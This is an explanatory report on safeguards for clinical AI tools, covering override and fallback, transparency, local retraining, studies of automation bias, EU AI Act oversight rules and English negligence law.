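# Fallback processes, transparency and local retraining as safeguards for clinical AI systems

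## How clinical AI tools fail, and what each safeguard is meant to do

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. Much of it follows fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. A growing share contains a statistical model that the vendor (the tool's developer and supplier) has fitted to the records or images of past patients. These tools mark suspicious areas on scans, suggest diagnoses, or estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says AI influences every stage of diagnosis, from triage to the planning of care.

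Clinical AI tools can be wrong, unavailable, or a poor match for the patients of the hospital that bought them. Hospitals have three safeguards against these failures, which act at different points between the patient's data and the clinician's decision. First, clinicians can override an output, deciding not to follow it for one patient, or use a fallback, a prepared way of doing the same work without the tool. Second, transparency means disclosing what the tool is for, how the vendor built and tested it, and what information it used for a particular patient. Third, local retraining uses the hospital's own data to change the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to calculate its outputs.

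### From patient data to a decision

A hypothetical tool checks ward patients for one disease. Every hour it collects data such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results from the electronic record, and a model turns them into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, an alert appears on the screen of a nurse or doctor, who then examines the patient, orders a test, starts treatment or does nothing. An imaging tool works the same way, with a scan in place of the record.

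The vendor usually controls the model, the hospital controls the data feed and often the threshold, and the clinician controls only how they respond to the output.

### Measuring how well a tool works

Suppose the tool runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 40 (4%) have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the tool flags. At a sensitivity of 60%, it flags 24 of the 40 and misses 16. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it leaves unflagged. At 83%, it leaves about 797 of the other 960 alone and raises about 163 false alerts. The staff therefore see roughly 187 alerts, of which 24 are right. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 24/187, or about 13%. In general form, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the disease:

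PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Even when a model doesn't change, its positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. On a ward where 1% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity give 6 true alerts and 168 false ones per 1,000 patients, a positive predictive value of about 3%. On a ward where 10% have it, the positive predictive value is 28%.

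A value of 13% can still be useful, because an alert roughly triples the patient's starting risk of 4%. Whether 24 correct alerts justify 187 interruptions depends on what an alert sets off (a second look is less of a burden than a biopsy) and on how many of the 24 patients the staff had already noticed. Plain accuracy is a worse guide, because a tool that never raised an alert would classify 960 of the 1,000 patients correctly, compared with 821 for this one.

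Sensitivity and specificity are measured at a single threshold. Developers also report the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. It is the probability that the tool scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The example contains 40 × 960 = 38,400 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the patient with the disease has the higher score in 30,720 of them. A tool that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly has an AUROC of 1. A hospital cannot work out from the AUROC alone how many alerts its staff will get.

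The AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the disease. If every prediction were twice as high as it should be, the AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change. But a threshold of 10% predicted risk would flag everyone whose true risk was above 5%.

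### Where the chain breaks

Inputs can be missing, such as a blood test that nobody ordered, or wrong, such as a weight in pounds entered in a field meant for kilograms. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warn of tools that return a low risk when relevant data are absent. A clinician who sees only the score cannot tell how little data it is based on. They recommend that the tool refuse to predict in such cases. This is a form of deferral, in which a preset rule makes the tool hand a case to a clinician instead of deciding it.

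Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. It can arise from a change of equipment. Challen and colleagues cite a system for reading retinal scans that worked well on images from one machine but not another, so its developers had to add a step to make the images comparable. Shift can also arise from differences between patients. A skin-cancer model built from photographs of lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy may do worse when screening the general population. Populations also change over time, and one model for predicting acute kidney injury produced more false positives as the condition became less common.

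Developers sometimes create a shift on purpose. Models train best on roughly equal numbers of patients with and without a disease, so developers rebalance the training set, and unless they correct for this afterwards, the model over-diagnoses the rare condition. Shift does not always do harm, though. A sepsis system trained on intensive-care patients also passed a test in a community hospital. A hospital can find out how well a model works on its own patients only by local validation, which means measuring the model's performance on them without changing the model. The model's scores may not show a problem, because it can make confident predictions even for patients unlike any in its training data.

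A threshold can be wrong even when the model ranks patients well. Suppose that raising it in the invented example cuts sensitivity to 40% and increases specificity to 95%. Staff now get 16 true alerts and 48 false ones, a positive predictive value of 25%, and the tool misses 24 patients instead of 16. Performance measures alone can't determine which setting is better, because that depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Challen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing dermatologists with a model. The dermatologists over-diagnosed malignant moles, which lowered their apparent accuracy but protected their patients. Training a model for accuracy alone does not encourage this caution.

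In an outage, the network, the record system or the vendor's server stops working, and so does the AI tool that depends on it. Staff will notice if an image reader fails to load. A failed warning tool is harder to notice, because a working one also gives no alerts when no patient is at risk.

The clinician is the last link in the chain. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Challen and colleagues describe clinicians accepting the output and no longer looking for confirmation, an effect that is reportedly strongest when the tool classifies a case as normal. They also describe automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when their shift is ending. A more reliable tool therefore makes fewer errors, but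 its users may catch a smaller share of them. AHRQ compares this to aviation in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots turned pilots into supervisors. Pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skill, until research, redesign and training reduced these problems.

Clinicians also ignore correct outputs. When seven in eight alerts are false, dismissing an alert is usually right, and clinicians come to dismiss the true ones out of habit.

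Clinicians' responses to a model's predictions affect the data it may later be retrained on. Challen and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain cancer patients a poor prognosis. Their doctors choose palliative over curative treatment, the patients die, and the record matches the prediction. Retraining the model on that record strengthens the error.

### What each safeguard can reach

| Failure | Override, deferral and fallback | Transparency | Local retraining |
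|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong input | Deferral works if a rule detects the gap; override works if the clinician does | Can show which inputs the tool used | No help, and bad records may enter the training data |
| Dataset shift | Override corrects single cases; suspending the tool stops the rest | Lets a hospital compare its patients with the vendor's | The most direct remedy, given enough sound local data |
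| Badly chosen threshold | Override disposes of false alerts, at a cost in time | Makes the setting open to challenge | Often unnecessary, since the hospital may only need to move the threshold |
| Outage | Fallback is the remedy | Little help | No help |
| Clinician follows a wrong output | Override is available, but the clinician does not use it | May prompt doubt, or add false confidence | Fewer wrong outputs, perhaps with less checking |
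| Clinician ignores a right output | No help; this failure is itself an override | May give a reason to take the alert seriously | May raise the share of alerts that are right |

Override lets clinicians dismiss the 163 false alerts in the worked example, but it can't help the 16 patients whom the tool missed, because no alert appeared for them. Those patients depend on a clinician who still looks for the disease unprompted. Staff need the same skill during an outage, and the aviation experience suggests that it fades when people stop using it.

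Transparency fixes problems only when someone acts on the information. AHRQ advises hospitals to ask vendors for validation data and known failure modes before buying a tool, and then to compare its real performance with the vendor's figures. It advises clinicians to ask which patients a tool is less accurate for, but acknowledges that they are often given new tools with minimal explanation or training.

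Of these safeguards, local retraining acts closest to the source of a failure, but it changes only the model. Some vendors now build it in. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, does so with its current sepsis model. If the only problem is that predicted risks run too high or too low, a hospital can use a simpler option, recalibration, which adjusts those risks to match local frequencies without changing the model's inner workings.

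### The legal categories

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software if it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded certain decision support software from that definition. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's final guidance from January, explains which functions the agency considers excluded, based partly on whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. Other software functions that meet the definition, including those meant for patients or caregivers, remain devices. Two tools that look alike on a ward screen can therefore be regulated differently, and the FDA does not review the exempt one as a device before a hospital uses it.

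The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024 and divides responsibility by role. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority in a professional setting. When a hospital buys a tool, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the European Commission's guidance on how the Act fits with medical device law, equates the provider with the "manufacturer" in device law. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidance also distinguishes the deployer from the "user" in device law, who is the professional or lay person handling the device.

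The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the EU regulations on medical devices and on laboratory diagnostics. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices qualify as high-risk, except some class I (low-risk) devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale.

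None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The later date applies to AI in medical devices, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* also notes. Until then, the device regulations govern these tools, along with the parts of the AI Act that already apply. One of those parts requires providers and deployers, including hospitals, to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

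From August 2028 the AI Act and medical device law will apply together. The European Parliament had wanted to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, whose products are exempt from most of the Act, but the final text moves only machinery. As a concession, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that the corresponding duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be reduced. That range includes the articles on transparency and human oversight, but not Article 26, which contains the main duties of deployers.

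If a vendor has lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until the design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to leave old models unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The double regime may not last. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, outlines a Commission proposal of December 2025 to simplify the device regulations and amend Annex I of the AI Act. The proposal would make device law the main framework and limit how far the Act applies to medical devices. Several national governments support that aim, according to the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical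 and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), which gave early 2027 as the expected date of Parliament's vote. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the vote would come in December. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text before the proposal can become law.

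## Overriding a single recommendation

A clinician might override a tool by declining to biopsy a nodule it marked as suspicious, or by reporting a scan as abnormal when the tool marked it as normal. Hospitals can use this safeguard from the first day, without new software or local data. But it depends on the clinician noticing the tool's errors, and it does harm whenever the clinician rejects a correct output.

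### When overriding helps

Let p be the tool's accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which its output is right. Let c be the chance that the clinician corrects a wrong output, and f the chance that the clinician spoils a right one. The final decision is right if the tool is right and the clinician leaves its output alone, which has probability p(1 − f). It is also right if the tool is wrong and the clinician corrects it, which has probability (1 − p)c. Together:

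joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The clinician's review adds (1 − p)c − pf to p, the accuracy of the tool alone. This gain is positive only when p is below c/(c + f).

Suppose a clinician corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 3% of right ones.

| Per 1,000 cases | Tool right in 90% | Tool right in 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs that the clinician corrects | 40 | 8 |
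| Right outputs that the clinician spoils | 27 | 29 |
| Joint accuracy | 91.3% | 95.9% |

Review raises accuracy by 1.3 percentage points with the weaker tool and lowers it by 2.1 with the stronger one, although the clinician behaves identically with both. Review has no net effect when the tool's accuracy is 0.40/0.43, or 93%. To avoid lowering accuracy with the 98% tool, the clinician could wrongly override at most 0.8% of its correct outputs.

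The comparison here is with a tool that decides alone, which few hospitals would allow. A clinician who is right in 85% of cases alone would still do better with either of these tools. The formula also counts every error as equally harmful. With the 98% tool, the clinician changes 29 right outputs to wrong ones and corrects 8 errors, so review would still be worthwhile if the errors corrected would have done, on average, about four times as much harm as the errors introduced.

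The values of c and f can also change. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a tool rarely errs. If that lowered c from 0.40 to 0.20, the break-even accuracy would drop from 93% to 87%.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers usually estimate c by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. In the best-known study, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had set the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes simulated reading experiments as a "signal" of harm,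 which ranks below a demonstrated effect.

Later trials moved from images to diagnostic reasoning, and from invented AI systems to large language models such as ChatGPT. Qazi and colleagues ran one between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

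Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the second group scored 14.0 points lower (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and the share of cases in which their leading diagnosis was right was 18.3 points lower. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the whole difference arose in those three, reasoning scores in them were about 28 points lower. The doctors did not have to look at the advice, and their training had covered its weaknesses. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

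A doctor can agree with a wrong output without having been misled by it, because doctors and models find some of the same cases hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to separate the assistant's influence from errors doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses in 140 of them, and ran in the background, hidden from the doctor, in the other 120. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it, compared with 38.8% where they couldn't, after adjustment.

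Over-reliance might explain only the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant (the interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8). The wrong suggestions came from the model itself, which makes them more realistic than planted ones, but there were only 98 consultations with wrong suggestions to compare.

Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the same assistant and 62.3% without it. The benefit was concentrated in hard cases, with a gain of 43.9 points in the hardest quarter and a loss of 7.7 points in the easiest. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory, and their grouping of cases exaggerates it, since a case counted as easy partly because the unassisted doctors happened to do well on it. The unassisted doctors also had no reference works to consult, and the study's listed affiliations include the assistant's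 vendor.

Clinicians may feel no less confident when they follow a tool's incorrect advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision support tool were right in 62.5% of cases when it suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. They tended to report more confidence when using the tool, but their confidence was not related to whether the tool was right. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

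### Rejecting right advice

Experts' self-confidence protects them from bad advice but can also lead them to refuse good advice. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. At a hospital in Seoul, three professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, with a model's diagnosis on the screen. The model alone was right on 95 of the 100.

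Working alone, junior residents were right on 54.4% of the images, senior residents on 65.0% and professors on 78.7%. With the model's help, the juniors reached 86.6%, the seniors 93.8% and the professors 89.7%, though every group still finished below the model. The clinician's original diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. Clinicians switched to the model's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Professors rejected it most often, in 34% of disagreements, and were right in 11 of those 26 cases. Junior residents were right in 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected it.

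These counts allow a rough estimate of c and f. The model was wrong on five images, or 65 readings, and clinicians were right in 33 to 38 of them, so c was a little over one half. That is far better than most of Dratsch's radiologists did. But clinicians were wrong in about 100 of the 1,235 readings in which the model was right, so f was about 8%. The break-even accuracy for those values is about 87%, below the model's 95%.

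Some of the 100 were probably not real rejections. In 33 readings, the clinician had agreed with the model's correct diagnosis three months earlier and now gave a different one, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation between readings. Without those, f falls to about 5%, but review still lowers accuracy. However, the conditions suited the model, because its training images came from the same hospital and the researchers kept only images on which two specialists had agreed. At a hospital with different equipment, p might be lower, and the professors' reluctance to accept the model's diagnoses might then improve accuracy.

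*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found a similar pattern in endoscopy for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases. Of the decisions they changed after seeing the AI's indication, 9% went from right to wrong even though the indication was correct. Experienced examiners did this significantly more often than others. The study suggests a possible reason is algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgement even when a computer's is better.

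With language models, the gap between AI alone and doctors using AI has been wider. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, points out that such results contradict what the field calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person with a computer will outperform either alone.

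In August, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors took the argument further in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct its errors is likely to make care worse, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that pairing people with AI improved results when people alone did better than AI, but worsened them when AI alone did better. The formula predicts this if f does not fall as p rises. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

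The essay acknowledges that most of this evidence comes from simulated exams, and that some recent studies found doctors matching or beating AI, for example on cases with atypical features. Two of its four authors have a commercial interest. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in that company and in OpenAI. But the finding that experts reject good advice doesn't depend on the essay, and it means a hospital that tries only to make clinicians more sceptical may lose as much as it gains.

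### How the screen shapes the decision

A good interface raises c without raising f. The designer's most basic choice is whether the clinician sees the tool's output before or after forming a judgement. Asking for the judgement first, a technique called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop the output from anchoring the clinician's thinking. The most direct recent test of it, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, had disappointing results.

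*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes that trial. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI tool for classifying heart sounds and cut its reliability in stages from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Those who had to make a judgment before seeing the tool's output did no better overall than those who saw it first, and in the last stage they did worse (52% against 65%). Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the tool had deteriorated, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. This was a laboratory test of a single skill, 38% of participants were still in training, and few real tools fail so abruptly.

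Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and students to look for abnormalities such as fractures on X-rays. Participants gave an answer, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, and then its diagnosis. The researchers chose a model that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback generally improved accuracy when the model was right but not when it was wrong, even though every participant had already given an answer.

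In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians answered four questions about a patient with chest pain and could then revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. Half saw the patient played by a white man and half by a Black woman. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other. Answering first evidently doesn't stop doctors from taking good advice. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so the study can't show whether answering first helps doctors resist bad advice.

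Judging a case before seeing the AI's output also leaves a record of the clinician's independent opinion. Without that record, a hospital can't tell whether the AI corrected the clinician's error or the two happened to agree. Patients prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people reading about a consultation were averse to diagnostic AI, but the aversion disappeared when the doctor looked at the AI's output only after making an independent assessment.

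Another remedy is to tell clinicians which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Each physician worked through six cases, three with planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. The researchers produced this rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families.

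The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is useful, but a hospital would probably see a smaller one. Other models are unlikely to share an error that researchers inserted by hand, so they can easily rate it low. When a model makes its own error on a hard case, the others may make the same error and show a green light. The trial also can't show which cue worked, because each physician got both or neither. A prominent red light on a correct recommendation would raise f, and the overall score doesn't separate that effect from the gain in c.

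Many tools ask the clinician to press a button to accept or reject the output. This makes the decision explicit and logs it, but pressing "accept" takes little thought. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an experiment in which most participants were nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less, on average, than the correct ones. The study contrasts this with earlier work on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. A logged acceptance rate of 95% could therefore mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking its output, and only a comparison with the patients' eventual diagnoses can show which is true.

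Some systems require a written reason for each override. These reasons can reveal a pattern, such as a dozen doctors noting in the same week that a tool has misread a new type of scan. But if only overrides require a reason, agreeing with the tool is quicker, which gives a doctor at the end of a long shift a motive to agree. A hospital can reduce this imbalance by offering a short list of reasons to choose from, or by also asking for a reason in a random sample of acceptances.

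Dismissing alerts also takes effort. An alert can appear quietly in the record, interrupt the clinician until dismissed, or block the next step, such as signing an order. In the worked example from the previous section, the tool raised 163 false alerts per 1,000 patients. If each took 20 seconds to dismiss, staff would spend 54 minutes on them. Blocking alerts would ensure that someone saw the 24 true ones, but they would also delay care for the 163 patients with false alerts and teach staff to dismiss alerts without reading them. Blocking makes sense mainly where an alert is nearly always right and ignoring it could cause serious harm. Even then, clinicians need a quick way to override it for exceptional patients.

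Finally, a hospital can send disagreements between the clinician and the tool to a second reader. With the 98% tool, a second reader who picks the right side in 80% of disagreements would restore about 24 of the 29 right outputs that the first clinician overrode, and keep 6 of the 8 corrections. Joint accuracy would rise from 95.9% to about 98.1%, slightly above the tool alone. The second reader would review about 37 cases in 1,000, or a few more if the clinician sometimes replaces one wrong answer with another. The second reader can't catch wrong outputs that the first clinician accepted, because only disagreements are sent for review.

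Researchers have tested another way of using a second reader in breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomised about 106,000 women to either this standard practice or a system in which AI helped decide which mammograms needed two readers. The AI-supported system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial shows that clinicians using a tool can outperform clinicians alone in routine care when the task is narrow and the programme has planned who reads what. It did not include a group in which the AI decided alone.

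### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission version consolidated to 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider may build some oversight measures into the product and specify others for the hospital to carry out. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

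The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
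- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The right to override thus applies to an individual case, while the stop procedure halts the whole system. A high-risk tool would be hard to reconcile with the fourth item if clinicians could not override alerts that blocked treatment. The law does not require a second reader, because Article 14 requires verification by two people only for certain biometric identification systems.

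Article 14 requires little of providers on automation bias. They must enable people to remain aware of the tendency, but awareness didn't protect the trained doctors in Qazi's first trial. The article doesn't expressly require providers to measure how often clinicians catch the tool's errors or how often they override its correct outputs. A tool with a visible reject button and a paragraph about automation bias in its manual might comply even if hardly anyone rejected a wrong output.

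Hospitals, as deployers, have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured override protocols and says that overseers must have the power and the technical means to deactivate a system.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so neither article binds the makers or users of medical AI before August 2028. The Commission may reduce the duties in Article 14 but not those in Article 26, so a vendor's duty to design a tool for oversight could shrink while a hospital keeps its full duty to staff that oversight.

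### The dispute over clinician review

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), published in the BMJ in May, argues against the whole approach. It begins with an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the output may lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right after an override, the patient has suffered a delay for which the doctor may be liable.

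They therefore argue that clinician review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. This assumes that clinicians with no time or attention to spare can also detect errors in a system whose workings they can't inspect. If they can't, review protects the developer better than the patient, because the doctor can always be blamed for missing the error.

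Other critics have reached similar conclusions. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the work of the legal scholar Price, who stresses workload and notes that rushed care is most common in poorly funded settings. Those settings have the least spare capacity to catch a tool's errors. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a Lancet article in which Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight more symbolic than substantive and propose moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

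The experiments support the factual part of this case, that clinicians miss a large share of wrong outputs, even after training and even when they make their own judgement before seeing the output. But the experiments do not show that review is worthless. In the study by Yi and colleagues, clinicians corrected about half of the model's errors, but they worsened the overall result by changing too many correct outputs to wrong ones. With a tool that was 85% accurate, the same behaviour would have improved accuracy overall. A hospital often doesn't know its tool's local accuracy until it has used the tool for some time, and it may not notice when that accuracy drops. Clinicians who review outputs in the meantime offer some protection in case p is lower than the vendor promised.

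There is also a reason for review other than accuracy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in October. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they argue that a treatment decision also involves weighing one patient's circumstances, accepting a risk and answering for the outcome, and that AI can't take on those responsibilities however accurate it becomes. With the thyroid nodule, a tool might be right about the chance of cancer but no help in judging whether a frail 88-year-old would want a biopsy. The formula can't capture this because it assumes that every case has one right answer.

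*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. This preference is a reason to keep a doctor in charge, but it is not evidence that the doctor catches errors.

Most critics of human review want to change its conditions rather than abolish it, so they are closer to its supporters than they seem. According to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene if their review is to protect patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends matching the depth of review to the risk. A draft patient leaflet would get ordinary professional checks, while risk alerts and diagnostic suggestions would require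 mandatory review, audit trails and local validation. It also advises against any deployment that transfers liability to clinicians without giving them meaningful control.

By that standard, the endocrinologist in the BMJ example has authority but little else. Ten protected minutes to look again, or a colleague to consult about the disagreement, would help the patient more than another reminder that the doctor makes the final decision. But these measures cost money, and a hospital that bought the tool to save time may be reluctant to spend the time saved on checking it.

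### The clinician's legal position

The AI Act does little to define what an individual doctor owes a patient. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains that the Act addresses providers and deployers, and covers a clinician only as the person the hospital has assigned to oversee the system. That person is responsible for oversight but depends on a system that others designed and installed. Claims by injured patients fall under national negligence law.

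Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains the English standard for medical negligence, which comes from two cases. Under Bolam (1957), doctors are not negligent if they act in line with a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Bolitho (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a professional consensus that is outdated or makes no sense. The patient must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the doctor fell below the standard and that this caused the harm.

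A doctor who follows a tool's wrong recommendation has a defence under the Bolam test if responsible colleagues would also have relied on the tool in that situation. The defence weakens if the doctor ignored plain evidence against the recommendation, such as a test result already in the notes, because it would then be hard to find a logical basis for relying on the tool. Automation bias is not in itself an excuse, since the doctor must still meet the standard of a reasonably competent professional.

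A doctor may also reject an output that turns out to be right. Berz argues that doctors have no automatic duty to defer to a tool, even one that outperforms the average doctor, because the legal test is what it was reasonable for the particular doctor to understand and do. In Berz's view, a duty to use or rely on AI arises only when the institution has validated and endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information about the tool and the particular output to make an informed judgement. This is a scholar's proposal, and courts may develop the law differently. They have already been willing to scrutinise a doctor's failure to use available diagnostic technology where a small chance of serious harm made that choice illogical.

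English courts increasingly treat clinical guidelines as evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from one without explanation risks being found negligent. If a hospital protocol or national guideline includes an instruction to act on a tool's alerts, an unexplained override could count against the doctor in the same way.

In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, took a stricter tone in 2024. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes its policy, which holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. The policy also acknowledges that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. It is professional guidance and does not decide negligence claims, but it shows how little allowance a licensing board may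 make for a tool's opacity. In October 2026, the American Medical Association published its own framework for dividing responsibility among the parties (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

These rules may encourage doctors to follow the tool. An endocrinologist who orders a needless biopsy can cite the alert in their defense, but if they override the alert and miss a cancer, it becomes evidence against them. Doctors who respond to this incentive will override fewer correct recommendations but also fewer wrong ones, which defeats the purpose of review when the tool is performing badly.

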